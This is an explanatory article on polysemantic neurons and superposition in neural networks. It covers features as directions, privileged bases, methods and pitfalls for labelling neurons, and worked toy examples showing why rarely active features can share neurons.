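# Polysemantic neurons and how sparse features lead to them

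## Neurons, features and sparsity

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that becomes active on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. This neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

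Because a polysemantic neuron stands for more than one thing, researchers can't find out what a network has learned by going through its neurons one at a time. This makes it harder to check whether the network has learned something unwelcome, such as a way of deceiving its users. Groups of neurons can still be informative. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons account almost entirely for how the model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs.

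The main explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has far more properties of its input to represent than it has neurons. Because each property appears in few inputs, several can share a neuron while rarely interfering with one another.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron in a neural network takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds a number called the bias (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). It then passes the total through a fixed function, and the result is the neuron's activation.

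In their worked example, the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the bias is 0.5. The products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, so the total with the bias is 0.87. The simplest common choice for the function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and keeps positive ones, so it leaves 0.87 unchanged. If the bias is −0.5 instead, the total is −0.13, so the ReLU returns zero and the neuron is inactive. A negative bias therefore sets a threshold that the sum of the weighted inputs must exceed for the neuron to activate.

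A layer is a set of such neurons that all receive the same inputs, each with its own weights and bias. It outputs a list of m activations, one per neuron, which the next layer takes as its input. In the small language model of Bricken and colleagues, m is 512. The activation function has to be nonlinear, meaning its graph is not a straight line. Otherwise, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single round of weighted sums.

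A training procedure adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples to make the network's predictions less wrong. The procedure doesn't require a neuron to have a meaning that a person could name.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "contains a dog", to use two examples from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). A stricter definition has proved hard to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and tentatively favors one, roughly that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would devote its own neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead requires that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors. Neither definition helps much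 in listing the features of a particular network.

There is more agreement on what a feature looks like from the inside. Take a layer with only two neurons. Its two activations fix a point on a sheet of graph paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. On the usual view each feature has an arrow of its own, its feature direction, which is the pattern of activity over the layer's neurons that stands for that feature. When several features are present, their arrows add up. For n features,

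h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where h is the list of m activations, fᵢ is the value of feature i (zero when it is absent) and wᵢ is its direction, itself a list of m numbers.

Suppose Korean text has the direction (1, 0) and HTML the direction (0.6, 0.8), both arrows of length one. A Korean web page on which the Korean feature has the value 2 and the HTML feature the value 1 then gives

h = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

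The first neuron responds to both features, the second only to HTML.

The dot product measures how much two directions overlap. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For vectors of length one, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

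A readout is the calculation by which a later layer, or a researcher, recovers a feature's value from the neurons. The simplest readout uses the same dot product. A single neuron in the next layer can do this, because its weighted sum is a dot product of inputs with weights. Reading the Korean feature off h gives 2.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.6, when the true value is 2. The extra 0.6 is interference, which is error in reading one feature caused by other features whose directions overlap with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits every readout of this kind into a signal and a cross-talk term. For Korean these are 2 and 0.6. For HTML the cross-talk is larger than the signal, at 1.2 compared with 1.

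If HTML had pointed along (0, 1), there would have been no interference. But a plane can hold at most two directions at right angles to each other, and a layer of m neurons can hold at most m. A direction for the cartoon franchise in the same plane must therefore overlap with at least one of the other two.

The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result close to the embedding of "queen". Directions are also a natural format for networks because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, most of a network's computation consists of linear operations.

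The hypothesis requires only the last step, from feature values to activations, to be a simple sum. The feature values themselves can be complicated functions of the input, just as whether a text is Korean is a complicated function of its characters. Shi and colleagues cite counterexamples in some models to the strong claim that all concepts are directions, but note that the idea of overlapping features requires only the weak claim that some are.

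Nobody knows a trained network's true features beforehand, so researchers have studied them in two ways. One is to build a toy model, a very small network trained on artificial data whose true features the researcher chose. The other is to fit a sparse autoencoder to a real network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The list that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 directions for a layer of 512 neurons.

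### Why neurons are special directions

If features are arrows, why should anyone care about the two axes of the graph paper? Turning the paper by any angle would leave the arrows where they are and change only their coordinates.

The choice of axes affects what the network computes because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Applied to the vector (1, −1), the ReLU gives (1, 0). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and turning the axes back returns the original (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for its directions. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

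Some parts of a network have no natural axes. In a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. Layers do this through weighted sums, and no ReLU acts on the total itself. One can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights on either side to match, and the network will compute the same function with quite different numbers in the stream. The stream's individual coordinates are not natural units, so there is no more reason to ask what one of them means than to ask what any other direction means.

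This argument is about architecture, and training can upset it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million weights and biases whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Rotating the finished model hardly affected its performance, so the network did not depend on these axes. They then trained new models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, and the excess of extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, a common procedure for updating weights, because it scales the update to each weight separately.

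The distinction also matters in practice. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units behind a language model's choice of verb, first among the activations just after the nonlinearity and then among the outputs of the same layers, which are weighted sums of those activations. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the activations, and they suggest this is because only the activations have a privileged basis.

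### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, which researchers observe by recording the inputs that activate it. A neuron that responds to a single feature is monosemantic.

Superposition is the claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (the m numbers in its list of activations) by using directions that overlap. Prieto and colleagues set two conditions for a group of features to be in superposition. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other, and some readout must recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. The second condition is needed because a feature that cannot be recovered is hardly represented. They measure recovery by comparing the readout's average squared error with the feature's variance, so that a perfect readout scores 1 and one that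 always guesses the feature's average scores 0. A group of fewer than m features can also meet both conditions, so having more features than dimensions is a separate requirement.

Polysemanticity and superposition are different properties, and each can occur without the other. Two features at right angles can lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons are then polysemantic, but nothing is in superposition. The residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition, although it has no neurons in the strict sense to be polysemantic.

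*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when a layer has more features than neurons, as in superposition, some neuron must respond to more than one feature, by the pigeonhole principle. Inferring superposition from a polysemantic neuron is much less safe. Bereska and Gavves list superposition as one of three candidate explanations, along with features that merely sit at an angle to the neurons and redundancy caused by noise in training. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each of the three contributes in a trained model.

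### Two kinds of sparsity

The word "sparse" causes similar confusion, because it can describe features or neurons.

Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature is active. If p is the probability that a feature is active on a given input, its sparsity is S = 1 − p. A feature present in one passage out of a thousand has p = 0.001 and S = 0.999. Many features of language must be far rarer. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about people of only modest fame, who presumably account for well under one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

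Activation sparsity is how few of a model's neurons, which are in its feed-forward layers, are active on one input. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that on average 92.7 percent of these neurons' activations are zero in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses the squared ReLU. In a much smaller model, the share of zeros was about 50 percent at the start of training and rose rapidly to 82 percent.

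Most current language models use smoother activation functions than the ReLU, and these produce many values near zero but few exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activations in such models to zero and recorded how many they could remove while keeping 99 percent of the model's performance. They could generally remove more from larger models.

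Equally sparse features can produce either dense or sparse neuron activity. A hypothetical layer might have 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, with each feature active independently with p = 0.001, so that about ten are active at a time. These numbers follow the ordering that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives for the whole subject: far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. If each feature raises the activity of a random half of the neurons, an input with ten active features leaves only about one neuron at zero. If each feature uses just five neurons, about 50 neurons are active and 950 are at zero.

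In the second case, each neuron responds to fifty features on average and is active on about 5 percent of inputs, nearly fifty times as often as any one of those features. Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, depends on this difference in frequency.

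## Neurons found to respond to unrelated things

In the early 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton was discussing what might make artificial neurons respond to several things, according to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The discussion stayed mostly theoretical until researchers began looking inside trained image classifiers about thirty years later.

### Mixed neurons in image networks

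Activation maximization is one way to find out what a neuron in an image network responds to. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. The result is an artificial picture that activates the neuron very strongly.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, objected that the usual way of visualizing a neuron, optimizing an image to activate it strongly, assumes the neuron detects only one type of thing. A classifier's output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront, and the usual method tended to jumble them in one picture. They grouped the training images of grocery stores into ten clusters by how similar the network's internal activity was, and started each optimization from the average of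 15 images in one cluster. This gave separate pictures of produce, a scene with a cashier and the building's facade. Neurons inside the network also had several such facets, and those in higher layers had more.

The things a grocery-store neuron responds to are varied but related, since they all belong in a grocery store. Other neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) generated several pictures for the same neuron at once, with a penalty for pictures that resembled each other. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, the pictures showed various kinds of balls. For another, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, they showed cats, foxes and cars.

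A well-known example is neuron 4e:55, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate the neuron show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each in recognizable detail. The paper therefore rejects the idea that the neuron detects something they share, such as a likeness between headlights and eyes. It also explains that such neurons make it harder to trace how a network computes. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, there are 25 possible relations between meanings but only one connection to infer them from.

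Other image networks have similar neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that Dreyer and colleagues found near the output of the classifier ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, so they may be a single feature, but the birds are harder to connect to them.

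### Mixed neurons in language models

The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean comes from a one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues trained to study. An HTTP request, the message a browser sends to fetch a web page, has no obvious subject, vocabulary or style in common with a conversation in a novel, and neither shares an alphabet with Korean.

Some other neurons in the same layer respond to things that are more closely related. One responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits, and also to program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, all of which could loosely be described as text for machines.

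Bricken and colleagues also looked for neurons that specialize in a particular script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training data. They found only one neuron with any Arabic among its 20 most activating examples, and just one of those 20 was Arabic. For Hebrew they found none. The model does represent both scripts, since a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer recovered a direction for each, but inspecting the neurons one by one would have missed them.

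According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues had seen signs of mixing earlier, in 2020, when they found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

### How researchers judge a neuron

No standard test for polysemanticity exists, but most studies follow some version of the same procedure.

1. Collect the inputs that activate the neuron most. The researcher runs a large collection of texts or images through the network, records the neuron's activation on each, and keeps the highest ten or twenty.
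2. Sample the rest of the range. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from every one.
3. Label the examples. A person or a language model describes what they have in common. If they fall into several groups, each group gets its own label.
4. Test the labels on new inputs. A good label should predict when the neuron will activate. Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude write a description of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activations on unseen text from that description.

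Researchers have tested a few neurons much more thoroughly. To check that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves at many angles, and each neuron activated only near its preferred angle. They also rotated real images and found that as one neuron stopped activating, the neuron for the next angle started. Finally, they worked out from the weights how the network detects curves and set the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original. Even so, they could not rule out that the neurons also respond to something else that rarely appears.

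Many studies have stopped after the first step, which makes neurons seem to respond to fewer things than they do. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the first neuron had a weight of 1 for Korean text and 0.6 for HTML. If neither feature ever exceeds 5, HTML alone can raise the neuron's activation to 3 at most, so every activation above 3 involves Korean. The top twenty examples could then all be Korean, with HTML appearing only further down the list, even if HTML pages were far more common in the data.

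*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that roughly fits this pattern. An automated search for inputs that activate the neuron found phrases such as "for example", the misspelling "exmaple" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Such phrases account for almost all activations above 5, but not for most of those below 5.

Bricken and colleagues tried to measure interpretability across the full range of activations. One of them scored 412 activation intervals from 162 units, without knowing which units were neurons and which were directions learned by the sparse autoencoder. The score reflected the scorer's confidence in an explanation and how consistently the examples fitted it. By their own rather subjective standard, anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for the learned directions and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that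 the scorer could not form a hypothesis. The gap is striking, but it comes from a single scorer and a single small model. A score of 0 also doesn't distinguish a neuron with four clear meanings from one with no discernible meaning.

### Patterns in random directions

People may also make the opposite mistake and see meaning where there is none. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this on BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They gave it about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of online novels.

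For each of 25 units, the researchers took the ten sentences from one collection that activated it most. They did the same for 33 random directions, each an arbitrary weighted sum of all 768 numbers. As a baseline, they drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern, without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 percent of the units, 82 percent of the random directions, and 14 percent of the random sets.

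A coherent set of top ten examples is poor evidence that a unit is special, because an arbitrary direction is just as likely to produce one. The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. Unit 221 appeared to detect questions about the meaning of songs in sentences from Quora, and historical events with dates in one set of Wikipedia text. In novels, its top examples were about people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections.

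"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction form a cluster. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so that cluster differs from one collection to the next. Overeager annotators added to the effect. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another recorded 23 in 40.

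The finding is weaker evidence about neurons than it may seem. The 768 units are coordinates of BERT's final output, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than other directions. Where the axes are privileged, neurons do seem somewhat more interpretable. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. The advice to use several collections of text still applies to neurons, because one that looks monosemantic on Wikipedia may have another meaning that never comes up there.

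### Shared words

A neuron may also look polysemantic because a word has more than one meaning. If a neuron is active both in a sentence about a bank loan and in one about a river bank, it might represent two unrelated ideas, or it might only respond to the word "bank".

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, set out to separate these possibilities. They compared pairs of sentences that differed in whether they shared a word and in whether they shared a meaning. For "bank", the four kinds of pair would look like this:

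| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and "violin" |

They used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. For every sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's neurons at the chosen word. They then used cosine similarity to compare the activations for the two sentences in a pair.

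Pairs that shared both a word and a meaning were the most similar, and pairs that shared neither were the least similar. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared only a word were more similar than pairs that shared only a meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

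They measure the size of the effect by dividing the difference between those two similarities by the difference between the highest and lowest of the four. The ratio is above zero when the word matters more than the meaning, and reaches 1 when the word accounts for all of the overlap. It falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last in GPT-2, and from above 0.9 to below 0.3 in Pythia-12B and Llama 2 13B. A decline makes sense because a model needs several layers to work out from context which kind of bank a sentence is about.

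Ait Hou and Hwa report two very different figures that bear on how much reported polysemanticity is due to shared words. When they applied standard measures to their sentences, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron had a word in common. But they had chosen the sentences for their ambiguous words, and they caution that the figure applies only to inputs of that kind. When they corrected the scores of GPT-2's neurons for shared words, between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons most specific to each word.

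The second number is more relevant to whether polysemantic neurons exist, and by that measure about nine in ten of them still count as polysemantic. Ambiguous words also can't explain the best-known cases. InceptionV1 processes images, not text, and Korean text, HTTP requests and English dialogue don't share an ambiguous word the way two sentences can share "bank".

### When are two things unrelated?

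Every method of finding polysemantic neurons relies on a judgment that two things are unrelated. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it responds to things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if it responds to things without one, such as dice and poetry. They admit that the distinction is subjective, since nobody has defined "shared meaning".

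Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may be responding to a single concept that the observer lacks. The essay *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* compares this to a culture with separate words for pedestrian gates and vehicle gates, whose members might think the English word "gate" has two meanings. Among the GPT-2 XL neurons it examines, the essay finds many that respond to varied examples of a fairly abstract concept, but hardly any that respond to unrelated things. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little physics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Its value rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the direction has two meanings.

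Such cases may well explain some apparent polysemanticity. However, it is hard to think of a concept that covers cat legs and car fronts but not dog legs, or citations and Korean but not French.

A loose definition can inflate the numbers further. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30 percent most strongly activated for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the neurons selected for favorable and unfavorable film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60 percent. Two random selections of 30 percent would already share 30 percent of their members. A neuron that responds to the names of actors would also count as polysemantic, because both kinds of review mention actors.

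### Counting a neuron's meanings

Recent methods use language models to carry out the whole procedure and give each neuron several labels instead of one. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, select 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations. An algorithm sorts the excerpts into five clusters by their content, and a language model writes a label for each cluster. The less the five labels resemble one another, the more polysemantic the neuron. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had labeled "possibly monosemantic", received labels that included numbers and time periods as well as indefinite articles. (Since "a" can mean "one", even these two may be related.)

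To test a label, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the chance that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one, so a useless label scores about 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels for a neuron scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an older method that writes a single label. This comparison favors PRISM because it has five attempts at each neuron. The average PRISM label scored 0.65 for GPT-2 XL and only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, so many of the Llama labels probably describe nothing that the neuron responds to.

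Because PRISM always makes five clusters, it can't count how many meanings a neuron has. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. A language model drafts a broad description from the neuron's top examples, and further steps break it into single conditions and group similar ones. The system then rewrites each group's description several times so that it better predicts the neuron's activation. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 concepts, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5.

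These counts depend on how finely the language model splits its first draft. Rewriting improves the descriptions but never changes their number, so a concept that predicts the neuron's activation badly still counts. In Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was between 0.39 and 0.52 even after rewriting. Like PRISM, NeuronScope works from strongly activating text, so it can miss meanings that appear only at weaker activations.

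An average number of concepts per neuron doesn't show what share of neurons are polysemantic, and neither does a sliding score. An average of 2.3 could mean that nearly every neuron has two or three meanings, or that most have one and a few have many. The closest figure comes from a project that had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7 percent. The other 98 percent include polysemantic neurons, but also neurons with no recognizable pattern and neurons that GPT-4 described badly.

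## Why rarely active features can share neurons

The idea that a short list of numbers can represent a much longer list of possible things is older than the study of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues point to two fields that work on the same problem. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field introduced in the 1990s, describes each item of data as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a long list. Compressed sensing, developed in the mid-2000s, is the study of how few measurements are enough to reconstruct a signal when most of its components are zero. In a neural network, the components are the features and the measurements are the activations of a layer's neurons.

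### From word senses to cars and dogs

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied sparse coding to word embeddings. The word "tie" can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. They argued that its embedding is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings each sense would have if it were its own word, with more frequent senses weighted more heavily.

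To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words of each pair with a single made-up word throughout the text, and trained an embedding for each made-up word. With ten pairs, the trained embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

They then looked for a list of directions from which they could build every word's embedding, using at most five directions per word. The best list had about 2,000 directions in a space of only 300 dimensions. Four of the five directions for "tie" were close to words for clothing, sports seasons, goalless draws and electrical cables. The fifth direction, close to "soprano" and "baritone", was a mistake.

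Word embeddings and layers of neurons both involve more directions than dimensions, with only a few directions in use at a time. They differ in that a word's embedding always contains all of the word's senses, while a layer of neurons represents only what is in the current input.

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that features can share neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network could evidently distinguish cars from dogs, since the earlier layer had a neuron for cars. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still determine which is present.

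Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that a small network imperfectly simulates a much larger one in which every feature would have its own neuron.

### Six features in four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons and must represent six features, each either present (1) or absent (0). Four neurons can form six pairs, so each feature can have its own pair. When a feature is present, it adds 1 to the activation of each neuron in its pair.

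| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTML | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A cartoon franchise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poetry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron now responds to three unrelated features. Neuron 1, for instance, responds to Korean text, HTML and the cartoon.

To read the feature that uses neurons i and j, add their two activations, subtract 1 and apply the ReLU:

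reading = ReLU(hᵢ + hⱼ − 1).

A single neuron in the next layer can do this with weights of 1 on the two neurons, 0 on the others, and a bias of −1.

If only Korean text is present, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). The reading for Korean is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, which is correct. HTML, the cartoon, recipes and poetry each share one neuron with Korean, so their readings are ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. Chess shares none, so its reading is ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0. The same reasoning applies to the other features, and every reading is 0 when no feature is present, so the readout is exact whenever at most one feature is present.

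When neuron 1 has an activation of 1, there are three possible inputs, and we can determine from the other neurons which one is present. The input is Korean text if neuron 2 is also active, HTML if neuron 3 is, and about the cartoon if neuron 4 is. Neuron 1 would seem ambiguous to a researcher who studied it alone, but the next layer always combines it with another neuron.

The code fails when two features are present at once. Korean text and chess together give (1, 1, 1, 1), so all six features read as present. Korean text and HTML together give (2, 1, 1, 0). Korean text and HTML then each have a reading of 2 instead of 1, and the cartoon and recipes falsely read as present.

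A better readout could correct the second failure but not the first. The four activations always add up to twice the number of features present, so (2, 1, 1, 0) must come from two features. Both must use neuron 1 and neither can use neuron 4, which leaves only Korean and HTML. But (1, 1, 1, 1) could come from Korean and chess, from HTML and poetry, or from the cartoon and recipes, and no readout can distinguish these pairs because their activations are identical. In principle, a readout could recover the other 12 of the 15 possible pairs.

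### Sharing compared with dropping features

The alternative is to give four of the features a neuron each and drop the other two, which then always read as absent. This layer has only monosemantic neurons, and it makes an error whenever at least one of the dropped features is present. The shared code makes an error whenever two or more of the six features are present. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the chances of an error are:

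- sharing: 1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵
- dropping: 1 − (1 − p)²

When p is small, the chance of an error is close to 15p² if features share neurons and 2p if some features are dropped. The 15 is the number of pairs of features, and p² is the chance that both features in a given pair are present. Making features ten times rarer therefore makes errors about a hundred times rarer with sharing, but only ten times rarer with dropping.

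The next table gives the chance of any error and the size of the errors. The size is the sum of the squared differences between the six readings and their true values, averaged over inputs.

| p | Any error, sharing | Any error, dropping | Squared error, sharing | Squared error, dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15% | 2.0% | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 19% | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 51% | 6.8 | 0.60 |

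Sharing is better by both measures at p = 0.01 and worse by both at p = 0.3. At p = 0.1, sharing makes errors on fewer inputs, but its average squared error is more than three times as large. The two codes have the same chance of an error at about p = 0.22 and the same average squared error at about p = 0.032.

The measures disagree because sharing makes larger errors. When dropping fails, usually only one reading is wrong by 1, for a squared error of 1. When two features are present in the shared code, four readings are wrong by 1, for a squared error of 4. If all six are present, every reading is 5 instead of 1, and the squared error is 96. For small p, the average squared errors are about 60p² for sharing and 2p for dropping, which are equal at p = 1/30.

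Which of the two measures is better depends on the next layer. If that layer works only when every reading is right, the better measure is how often any error occurs. If small errors do little harm but large ones do a lot, the squared error is more informative. Whether features are "sparse enough" to share neurons therefore depends on the measure as well as on p.

Whether sharing works also depends on the number of features. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, so it could give each of 4,950 features its own pair. With p = 0.01, about 50 of those features would be present at once, and the readings would be useless. With p = 0.0001, two or more would be present on only about 9 percent of inputs. By comparison, giving 100 features a neuron each and dropping the other 4,850 would cause an error on about 38 percent of inputs. Sharing therefore depends on how many features are active at the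 same time, and rarity helps by keeping that number low.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two features share one number h that can be positive or negative, such as one coordinate of the residual stream. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. The reading for the first feature is ReLU(h), and for the second it is ReLU(−h).

If only the first feature is present, h = 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h = −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The readings are wrong only when both are present, because the features cancel out and both readings are 0. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an average squared error of p. Sharing the neuron therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces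 the error fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0002.

The comparison slightly overstates the error from dropping a feature. Shi and colleagues note that guessing the dropped feature's average value is better than guessing zero. This reduces the error from p to p(1 − p) and moves the crossover from 1/2 to 1/3, but it makes little difference when p is small.

The ReLU is essential here. A linear readout multiplies h by a constant and adds another constant, so its graph is a straight line. To detect the first feature, the readout must rise as h goes from 0 to 1. It must then fall by the same amount as h goes from 0 to −1, which happens when the second feature is present. The ReLU is flat on one side of zero, so the second feature doesn't change the reading.

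The best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance of each feature. Both features have the variance v = p(1 − p). Since they are independent, h has the variance 2v, and its covariance with the first feature is v. The share of the first feature's variance that a straight line can explain is the squared correlation:

v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2.

The share of variance that a linear readout explains doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't improve when features are rarer. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is about 99 percent at p = 0.01 and approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that a poor score from a linear readout doesn't show that a feature is absent.

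Three features can share a plane in a similar way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −1/2, so a single active feature gives negative totals for the other two, which the ReLU turns into zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates the limits of this arrangement with colors. Red, green and blue each get one of the three directions, and a color is a sum of the three in different amounts. Dark red, with one third red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon color with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If colors can have at most two of the three components, salmon is ruled out and every point stands for one color. So even with the widest spacing possible for three directions in a plane, the code works only if some combinations never occur.

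### How many directions fit

A code that assigns each feature a pair of neurons fails when two features are active at once. Representing more active features at once requires directions that overlap less.

A layer of m neurons can have only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m. The best-known result of this kind is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. By this lemma, any n points can be mapped into a space whose dimension is proportional to the logarithm of n, with the distances between them almost unchanged. This means n perpendicular vectors can be mapped into a much smaller space and remain almost perpendicular.

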